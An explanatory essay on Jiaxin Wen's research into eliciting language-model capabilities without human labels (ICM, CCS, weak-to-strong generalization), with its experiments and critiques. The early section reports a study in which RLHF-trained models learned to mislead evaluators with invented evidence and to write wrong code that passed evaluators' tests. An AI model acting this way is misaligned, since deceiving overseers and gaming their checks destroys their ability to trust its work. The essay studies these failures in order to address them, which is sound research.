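# Jiaxin Wen's case for eliciting superhuman capabilities without human labels

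## Why train a model without human labels?

Jiaxin Wen is an AI alignment researcher and PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, who spent part of 2024 as a scholar in the mentoring programme MATS, according to MATS's profile page *Jiaxin Wen*. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), he and fourteen co-authors, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, argue that a language model can learn a task from labels it generates itself, and they present an algorithm for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

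A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting pretrained or base model can continue almost any document but does not readily follow instructions, so developers train it further. This later stage, post-training, usually depends on labels, which are judgments attached to examples, such as "correct" for the solution to a sum or "A is better than B" for two replies to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works well as long as people can tell good output from bad.

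### The 2024 study of RLHF

Wen's earlier research examined what happens when people can't reliably judge a model's work. At MATS, he led an experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), that tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing the people who check it. The models in the experiment are now several generations old.

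They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the reading dataset QuALITY, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the coding dataset APPS, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The reading task had two versions of the reward model, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and one on the general preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the coding task. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests per program, so the authors rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

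Then people judged the outputs, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Approval of the models' outputs rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely moved. The evaluators also got worse at their job:

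| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase in accepted wrong outputs as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for code. These are percentage-point increases, and both rates rose by about 60% relative to their starting values.

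The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After RLHF, the reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, whereas the earlier model had sometimes defended one answer and then endorsed the other. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the authors rewarded true correctness instead, the models did improve and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

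After the study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, reran it, and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the numbers in the table are weak evidence of how much a model trained with sound RLHF would mislead people.

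### The argument

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the announcement of the ICM paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues start from the same worry, that standard post-training might teach models "to tell us what we want to hear even if it's wrong". The argument from this worry to training without human labels has four steps.

1. Human supervision becomes less reliable as tasks get harder.
2. A model trained on unreliable supervision learns the supervisor's errors, or learns to exploit them.
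3. A pretrained model already represents concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness.
4. Post-training therefore needs only to elicit these concepts, meaning to get the model to use what it has already learned. It doesn't have to teach them, and so it may not need labels from people.

People clearly misjudge hard tasks when they are hurried. Even before RLHF, the evaluators in the 2024 study were wrong on roughly a third to two fifths of the outputs they saw. However, the reference answers for the reading task also came from people, who had worked without a time limit. The argument therefore depends on a forecast that there will be a range of tasks where patient experts fail too. Jan Leike, a co-author of the ICM paper, made this forecast in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argued that AI progress does not raise the difficulty of the tasks people can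 reliably evaluate, so RLHF should begin to fail at some point. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave an example of such a task, imagining an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code that nobody can properly check for safety.

The claim that models pick up their supervisors' errors is also empirical, and it does not depend on the 2024 study. Burns and colleagues found direct signs of it in experiments where both supervisor and student were language models.

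In the ICM paper, Wen and colleagues cite several lines of research to support the claim that the concepts are already in the pretrained model. Yang Yue and co-authors found that a pretrained model allowed many attempts at each problem solves at least as many problems as its post-trained counterpart, so post-training seems to have made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Others found that a model's internal activations carry strong signals of whether its reasoning is correct. All this research concerns tasks that people can already do and have written about at length. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their own work, noting that pretraining text is full of human-level performance, which may make human-level skill artificially easy to elicit, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit.

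So the last step is partly a bet about future models. It could fail even if a model has the relevant knowledge, because the model may have no reason to apply it to the task its developers have in mind. The ICM authors expect unsupervised methods to beat human supervision once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks of interest. Wen, in *Jiaxin Wen*, an archive of his forum comments, wrote that such methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". In the same comment he distinguished elicitation from scalable oversight, which keeps human labels but tries to improve them by helping people judge difficult outputs, for instance by having one model criticize another's work.

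### Contrast-consistent search

If a model already represents truth, one might try to read it directly from the model's internals. Collin Burns, a co-author of the ICM paper, had tried this three years earlier. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which answers yes-or-no questions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. CCS uses no labels and does not change the model.

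The method begins with a contrast pair, which is two texts made from the same question. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so exactly one is true. The researcher runs the model on each text and records its activations.

One text in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so their activations differ in a way that has nothing to do with which text is true. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset from the activation of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts. The two groups then no longer form separate clusters, and the hope is that the most prominent difference left within a pair is that one text is true and the other false.

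Next comes a probe, a very small classifier that turns the activations for a text into a number between 0 and 1. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and squashes the result into that range. The number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. With no correct answers to learn from, the probe's weights have to come from a loss, a penalty that training makes as small as possible, and the CCS loss has two terms for each pair:

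- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Alone, this term would allow a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. The confidence term penalizes that probe by 0.25 and shrinks only as one of the two probabilities approaches zero. It would not work alone either, because a probe could assign both texts a probability near zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the consistency term is 0 and the confidence term is 0.01, for a total close to the minimum. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5.

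Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss the same, so the loss doesn't show which is which. In their evaluation, the authors used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to choose between the two that in principle needs no labels.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any lean towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true labels gave 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between direct asking and the supervised probe. In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on the motive, the authors put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to induce further wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that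 model did not fall.

### The objection from other features

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features do. Their first theorem applies to any property that divides the questions in two, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are 0 and the probe scores perfectly, even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

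The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a probe as simple as a weighted sum could express them. The authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore also ran experiments. In one, they took film reviews, which CCS can normally sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes had instead learned to perfectly separate the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

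A more lifelike version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random, and the probes tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, a character called Alice gave wrong answers only when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Her opinion on the final text was not in the prompt, but nearly half of the CCS probes predicted it, while two simpler clustering methods mostly gave the right topic. Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the film-review test, a probe might merely detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice.

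They also found that CCS agreed closely with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use logical consistency. This suggests that the consistency loss contributed little and that CCS found whatever was most prominent after normalization. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the same weakness. Normalization removes the most salient difference between the two texts, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

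Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem, even if they added more consistency conditions. To predict internet text, a model must keep track of what many different people believe, including political groups and superstitious people. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth.

In the ICM paper, Wen and colleagues accept the objection to CCS and answer it with a second condition, mutual predictability, which requires that the model can confidently infer each label from all the other labelled examples. Labels that follow a concept the model understands can meet this condition, but many others can't. For example, true-or-false labels assigned by coin toss can satisfy every rule about negation, yet nobody could guess a missing label from the rest.

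Mutual predictability rules out the arbitrary labellings covered by the theorem, but it does less to rule out those in the experiments. A model that sees many examples marked "true" whenever they end in "Banana" could presumably work out the pattern, and the same goes for Alice's opinions. Both labellings are coherent, so mutual predictability alone gives no reason to prefer the truth to either. Truth would have to be more salient, meaning that the model more readily picks it out as the thing that distinguishes the examples, with some help from the wording of the task. The ICM paper reports much higher accuracy than CCS on three benchmarks, but in a comment under the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up experiments became more doubtful that mutual predictability was the reason. The same commenter raised the case that matters most in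 practice, where a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

One compromise between fully trusting human labels and not trusting them at all is to train a model on the flawed labels and hope it becomes more accurate than they are. This is called weak-to-strong generalization, and Burns and colleagues tested it at OpenAI in 2023. They had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

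The experiment trains three models. A small one learns a task from the correct labels and becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, mistakes included, and a large pretrained model learns from those labels. Finally, a copy of the large model learns from the correct labels, to show what it can do with ideal supervision. The authors' measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), places the large model's result on the scale between the other two:

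PGR = (result with weak labels − weak supervisor's result) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's result)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels reaches 75%, and the same model trained on correct labels would reach 80%, the ceiling. The large model has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A model that copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. The measure is still in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a later project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues with Wen as joint first author, AI agents try to raise PGR.

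The large models nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 standard language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues suggested that the supervisor does not have to teach the strong model anything new, only to elicit what it already knows, and Wen's argument relies on this explanation. Results were mixed on chess puzzles and worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, where PGR was usually around 0.1 and hardly ever above 0.2.

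Part of the trouble was that the students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, as the student fitted the supervisor's errors more closely. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, and may therefore imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's.

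Their most successful remedy on the language datasets was an extra term in the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. Training the student to rely less on its supervisor in this way raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

Wen and colleagues call unsupervised elicitation a special case of weak-to-strong generalization because both aim to bring out what a strong model can do when only weak supervision is available. ICM is the extreme case because it ignores the weak human labels altogether, so the model cannot learn the mistakes in them. PGR still applies, since one can compare the result with the accuracy of the human labels and the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels.

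Training without human labels also discards useful information. Even careless labels carry information about which task people meant, and a few hundred preferences between replies partly show what "helpful" means to the people who gave them. A related approach, easy-to-hard generalization, tries to keep that information by training on examples simple enough for people to label correctly, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Without labels, people have to convey the task through a written description and a few logical rules, and rely on the model's understanding of the description for the rest.

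## How does the algorithm choose labels?

ICM takes a set of unlabelled examples, a description of the task, a rule for spotting contradictory labels, and a pretrained model, and produces a label for each example. Developers can then give the model the labelled examples to imitate in a prompt, or fine-tune it on them, which means training it further so that its weights change.

Wen and colleagues turn every task into true-or-false claims. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each example consists of a problem, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". In Alpaca, a set of user requests with two replies each, the model judges the claim that one reply is more helpful and harmless than the other. Under the contradiction rules, two solutions to the same maths problem can't both be true if their final answers differ, and "A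 is better than B" can't be true together with "B is better than A".

### The score

Many sets of labels obey these rules, so ICM needs a way to rank them. It gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

To compute P(D), the mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples in a prompt, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the results. Each logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so P(D) is never above 0. I(D) counts contradictions. The constant α, initially set to 50, determines how much weight predictability gets relative to contradictions.

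The paper illustrates the idea with four examples, two about honesty and lying and two about correct code and code that hacks its tests. Suppose that the two claims in each pair contradict each other, so that only one of them can be true. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones:

| Labels | Probability of each label (invented) | 50 · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
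| True for honesty and correct code, False for lying and hacked tests | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True for honesty and hacked tests, False for lying and correct code | 0.3 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True for all four | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Endorsing both honesty and hacked tests breaks no rule, but no obvious concept connects the two, so the score is very low.

Labelling everything "True" creates a different problem, because a model that has just read a run of "True" labels will readily predict another, whatever the claim. These labels contain two contradictions, and the formula counts each one twice because it goes through the pairs in both orders. The resulting penalty of 4 is still too small, so the useless labels score higher than the correct ones. Even with α at 20, the lowest value the authors mention, the useless labels score −8.1 and the correct ones −8.4. Adding more examples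 of the same kind wouldn't help, because the gain in predictability and the penalty would grow at the same rate.

### The search

A thousand true-or-false examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM therefore builds up a good set gradually, using a method inspired by simulated annealing. This is a search technique that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, to avoid getting stuck, and does so less and less often as the search goes on. The procedure is:

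1. Label eight randomly chosen examples at random and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example. An unlabelled example gets a much higher chance, for instance 100 times higher, if a contradiction rule connects it to one that already has a label. Examples that already have labels can come up again, which lets ICM correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable after reading all the other labelled examples.
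4. Repair any contradictions that the new label creates.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and the stage of the search, and otherwise undo it.
6. Return to step 2.

Starting with eight labelled examples is a compromise. With no initial labels, the model had too little context about the task and did little better than chance. Labelling every example at the start, either at random or with the model's first guesses, often left the search stuck with bad labels.

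To repair a contradiction, ICM lists every combination of labels that the rule allows for the two examples and picks the one with the highest score. It does this before deciding whether to keep the new label, so a correct label can overturn an earlier wrong one. Without the repair, ICM might reject the correct label because it contradicts the earlier one. ICM includes this step because maximizing U alone left many contradictions, as one would expect from the table.

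However, in the paper's pseudocode, ICM makes a repair only if it raises U. Getting from "True for all four" to the correct labels takes two repairs and lowers U from −14.3 to −21.1, so ICM would reject at least one of them. The repair step is therefore probably better at keeping contradictions out of a small set of labels than at removing them from a large set that already has many.

The chance of keeping a change that lowers the score is e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is called the temperature. At step n, with the paper's settings,

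T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 · ln n)

At step 1 the temperature is 10, so ICM keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. By step 100 the temperature is about 1.8, and ICM keeps such a change about 6% of the time. ICM also has a minimum temperature of 0.01, but the temperature falls so slowly that no real search would reach it.

Even a good label can cause a fall of this size. Every new label adds another negative term to P(D), so at α = 50 a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers U by 5.3 unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. Late in the search, ICM may therefore reject labels that the model is fairly sure of. Wen et al. noticed that a high α tends to produce better labels but can cause frequent rejections, and they sometimes reduced it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. At α = 20 the same label lowers U by 2.1, and ICM would keep it about 31% of the time at step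 100.

In a test with 128 examples, ICM needed an average of 2.0 iterations per label on Alpaca, 3.9 on GSM8K, and 2.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each iteration takes a lot of computation, because ICM recalculates P(D) by running the model once for every example labelled so far. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who ran the published code, point out that labelling n examples therefore takes at least n/2 runs per label on average, so the total grows with the square of n. For 256 examples it is at least 33,000 runs, most with long prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this took them hours on four H200s, which are high-end AI chips.

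### The scalable version

The original algorithm also can't handle long inputs, because the prompt has to hold all the other labelled examples. About 160 Alpaca examples fit. A single example from a commercial assistant's training data can run to thousands of tokens, so far fewer fit. Wen and colleagues listed this as one of two important limitations when they announced ICM in 2025.

The paper's January 2026 revision adds a version of the algorithm that uses fine-tuning instead of examples in the prompt. The model is fine-tuned on the other labelled examples, so the prompt needs to contain only the example being labelled. Doing this exactly would mean fine-tuning a separate model for each label, using all the other labels. The scalable version approximates this by splitting the data into parts called folds. For each fold, it fine-tunes a model on the labels in all the other folds, then uses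 that model to relabel the examples in the fold. With 5,000 examples and ten folds, a round takes ten training runs instead of 5,000.

The algorithm starts with the model's own labels for the entire dataset. After relabelling each fold, it repairs contradictions more simply than the original does. Within each group of examples that a rule connects, such as all the solutions to one maths problem, it keeps the label that the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. Each group stays within one fold. Otherwise, a model trained on "A is better than B" could presumably work out the label for "B is better than A" without judging the replies. Once every fold has new labels, the algorithm trains the model on all of them and begins another round.

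This is a substantially different algorithm. It never calculates U and has no step for rejecting labels. It favours mutual predictability only indirectly, because each label comes from a model trained on many of the others. It also starts from a full set of the model's guesses, a starting point that often trapped the original search. A good result with one version is therefore only indirect evidence that the other works.

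*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method that restarts training each round, because repeatedly training a model on its own output usually leads to "model collapse", a progressive loss of quality. The pseudocode for scalable ICM carries the trained model over into the next round, which may put it at greater risk of collapse.

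### Why coherence might track truth

The score does not measure whether labels are true. Qiu and colleagues argue that a search for coherent labels should still find true ones because the information comes from the pretrained model's prior, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to answers before any training on the task. On their account, the search adds no knowledge and only finds which answers the prior favours when all of them are considered together.

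To measure coherence, they put the questions in some order and take the probability of the first answer, then of the second answer given the first, and so on. They add up the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities. If the model's probabilities follow the rules of probability, the order makes no difference and the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Without its minus sign, the sum is also the number of bits needed to write the answers in the most efficient code, so a coherent set of answers is one that can be compressed well.

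In their example, a prior gives a probability of 0.3 to a person having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the remaining 0.7 equally among four combinations, with mustard or some other sauce on the burger and ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. Mustard is therefore more probable than mayonnaise on the burger (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise on the fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, while mustard with ketchup has only 0.175. The most probable combination therefore differs from the best guesses made for each food separately. If a model's errors are scattered and its true beliefs support one another, considering its answers together should correct some of the errors.

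Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related method that has N correctly labelled examples. The method chooses the answers that best fit those labels, minus a penalty for incoherence. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2b + log₂ e

Here b is the number of bits needed to describe the true answers under the prior. In an invented example where N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 85% if the prior makes the true answers probable enough to describe in 50 bits, and about 55% if they take 500 bits. Success therefore depends on how well the prior matches the process that generates true answers. The paper's main theorem generalizes this by showing that, among penalties based on description length, the one that uses the closest-matching prior gives the highest lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The authors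 argue that a pretrained model is the closest match available, because it has learned from the most data.

The theorem holds only when δ is far smaller than the probability that the prior gives to the set of answers. A method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others on typical problems, and Qiu and colleagues say they haven't compared it with other kinds of penalty. A bigger limitation for ICM is that the guarantee assumes some correct labels, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a trained model's prior can stand in for the labels it learned from, so that maximizing coherence alone gives the same result if the number of unlabelled examples is right. Their argument relies on two approximations that they don't prove.

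ICM also maximizes mutual predictability, which differs slightly from coherence. Coherence measures how predictable each answer is from the earlier ones, while mutual predictability measures how predictable it is from all the others. In the sauce example, anyone who has mayonnaise on one food certainly has it on the other, so the mayonnaise pair gets a mutual predictability of 0, the highest possible. It would still get 0 if its joint probability were 0.03 instead of 0.3, although it would then be the least coherent of the five combinations. Mutual predictability therefore measures how well the labels support one another, but not how plausible the whole set was to begin with. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to nearly agree when there are many loosely related examples and each extra one barely changes the predictions.

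Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS, that false beliefs can be as consistent as true ones, applies here too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most sets of false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, contradict the model's training data, which lowers their coherence. Their condition for success is that the true answers are more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior. This condition seems too weak, because the algorithm searches for the most coherent set, and a single false set that is more coherent than the true one is enough to lead it to the wrong answers. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the prior is enough to single out the best set of answers.

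Their experiments give the theory some support. One compared pretrained, chat and reasoning models as priors, checking how closely coherence under each tracked the LMArena ratings of eight other models. As the priors got larger, the match improved fastest for pretrained models and slowest for chat models. This favours ICM's use of pretrained models, though the ratings come from visitors' votes, which are a poor stand-in for truth. In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers. Under the best setting, its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds.

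In a third experiment, which the authors call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same with twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones. The answers became more alike, but the scientific ones took on the style of the emotional ones. When asked how photosynthesis works, the model ended up using phrases like "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

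## Do the experiments show that it works?

Wen and colleagues first tested ICM on three benchmarks with known answers: GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. For each, they ran the algorithm on 2,000 to 2,600 unlabelled training examples, gave the model the resulting labels to learn from, and measured its accuracy on separate test examples. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two.

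They then repeated the test with labels from outside the model. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, these were the datasets' reference answers, called golden labels. A GSM8K solution counted as correct only if both its final answer and its intermediate steps were right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the steps. Alpaca has no objective answers. Each training label records one person's preference, and each test label is the majority vote of four people.

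| Benchmark | ICM | Golden or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53.0% |

The CCS figures are generous, because they are its best results across all the model's layers and both readings of "true" and "false". Without any examples or training, the pretrained models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so ICM took them from near chance to roughly the level of golden labels. ICM also beat the chat versions of the models, which had had extensive post-training.

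The authors wrote that these results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true". To make sure they hadn't accidentally trained on the real labels, they reran ICM on a copy of the data with those labels removed. One co-author also replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code.

ICM's lead over human labels on Alpaca is less certain than its lead over CCS. It was only 2.5 percentage points, and with 933 test examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Labels from GPT-4o, a much more heavily trained model, gave an accuracy of 65.2%, about the same as human labels.

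The models might also have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. Wen and coauthors could not check this for Llama, but they point out that its accuracy was close to chance before elicitation and that they had changed the format of the questions. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that had memorized the answers might still need prompting before it used them, and ICM could then be eliciting memories of the test.

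### The superhuman test

People can do all three benchmark tasks, so the paper adds a fourth at which the model is much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one by the man. Its accuracy was 79.7% with ICM and 80.5% with golden labels. Five freelancers, all native speakers with experience in reading and writing, averaged about 60% on a sample of 100 pairs.

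"Superhuman" here means more accurate than these five people. The 20-point gap is too large to be explained by the small sample, but a specialist in identifying authors might have done better than the five did. The researchers could score the task because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Nobody would have such a record in the situation that motivates ICM, so the experiment tests whether a model can outperform its human supervisors, but not whether anyone could tell that it had.

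The freelancers also labelled 48 training examples, with 53.8% accuracy, and prompting the model with these labels worked much less well than ICM. But labels this close to chance are an easy baseline to beat. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a set of follow-up experiments from January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got about 75% on this task by asking the same model directly, compared with about 65% in the ICM paper. They are unsure what explains the difference, but suspect the format of the prompt. Golden labels gave them about 78%. On these figures, the model was already far better than the freelancers without any special method, and there was little left to elicit.

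### The Claude assistants

The most ambitious experiments applied ICM to training a general assistant. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 comparisons between replies from the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku and discarded the human judgments. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the comparisons, trained a first reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the full set. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the final model scored 75.0%, against 72.2% for one trained on the human judgments.

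They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The unsupervised assistant won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. A third reward model, the one used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the replies in place of human raters. Both assistants were far from state of the art at the time. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant, which they attributed to longer training, more data and a better reward model. They had built both of their reward models on the older Claude 3 Haiku, which they called an oversight.

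The claim in the January 2026 revision is more modest, but it concerns a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant based on that model and trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

Another experiment in the revision suggests why the advantage shrank. Wen and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet, using 512 or 5,000 comparisons labelled either with ICM or with the high-quality human judgments that Anthropic uses in production. ICM's average score on RewardBench rose with model size, from 0.63 to 0.74 with 512 comparisons and from 0.69 to 0.79 with 5,000. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM scored slightly higher than the human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but lower on Claude 4 Sonnet.

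Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult parts of the test, tricky chat replies and maths. The exception was the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels, which reached 0.66. Wen and colleagues explain that an unsupervised method can't go beyond what the model already knows, but good outside labels can teach it something new.

This explanation fits the argument for ICM, because people could judge these comparisons well. But it also means the result can't confirm the authors' forecast that ICM will beat human labels once models are broadly superhuman. The human labels helped the stronger of the two models more, and if that continued, unsupervised training would have an advantage only on tasks where human labels are bad. ICM's more favourable result came from unequal amounts of data: 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM beat 512 labelled by people, by 15.2%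 on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. That matters when expert labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are cheap, which is probably the more common case for hard tasks.

### Which parts of ICM matter?

To find out why ICM worked, Wen and coauthors varied parts of it. They first tested whether the models were just insensitive to bad labels. They added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set in prompts. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results, perhaps because its errors fit the model's own understanding of the task.

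With Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, starting the search from entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy moderately, while starting from random labels worked about as well on average as starting from correct ones. Removing the rule against contradictions had little effect on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and coauthors concluded that the rule mainly prevents this collapse, and that mutual predictability is the most important part of the algorithm.

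Shrivastava and colleagues removed mutual predictability itself, which none of these tests did, by building simpler methods that don't explicitly search for it. In the simplest, they gave the model a few examples with random labels, half "True" and half "False". This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many golden labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of golden labels. Such examples carry no information about which answers are right, but they show the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with.

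Random labels did less well on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with four examples, while golden labels reached about 68% with sixteen. To close this gap, the authors tried bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples:

1. The model labels a batch of examples with no help.
2. Eight of these predictions go into a prompt, and the model labels a new batch.
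3. Up to 128 of the new predictions go into the prompt for the test questions.

With contradictions also removed after each round, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on bootstrapped labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels. Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, whereas ICM had taken hours to label 256. Because of this speed, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a later set of stress tests, includes bootstrapping among its methods.

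So near-golden accuracy on these benchmarks is weak evidence for ICM in particular. The test with random errors doesn't change this, because bootstrapped labels also come from the model and presumably fit its understanding in the same way. But mutual predictability may still matter, because each bootstrapped label depends on earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predictable from one another even though no step measures this. The experiments count only against the need for ICM's compute-intensive search.

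Fabien Roger, who co-wrote both the follow-up and the revised ICM paper, wrote the forum comment that questioned the role of mutual predictability. He was initially excited by ICM and adapted mutual predictability to train a probe on a model's activations, with almost perfect results in a first test. In the follow-up experiments, his probe did about as well as CCS, and both were often close to a probe trained on correct labels. Some of ICM's large lead over CCS in the table may therefore come from prompting or fine-tuning a model instead of reading its activations with a probe.

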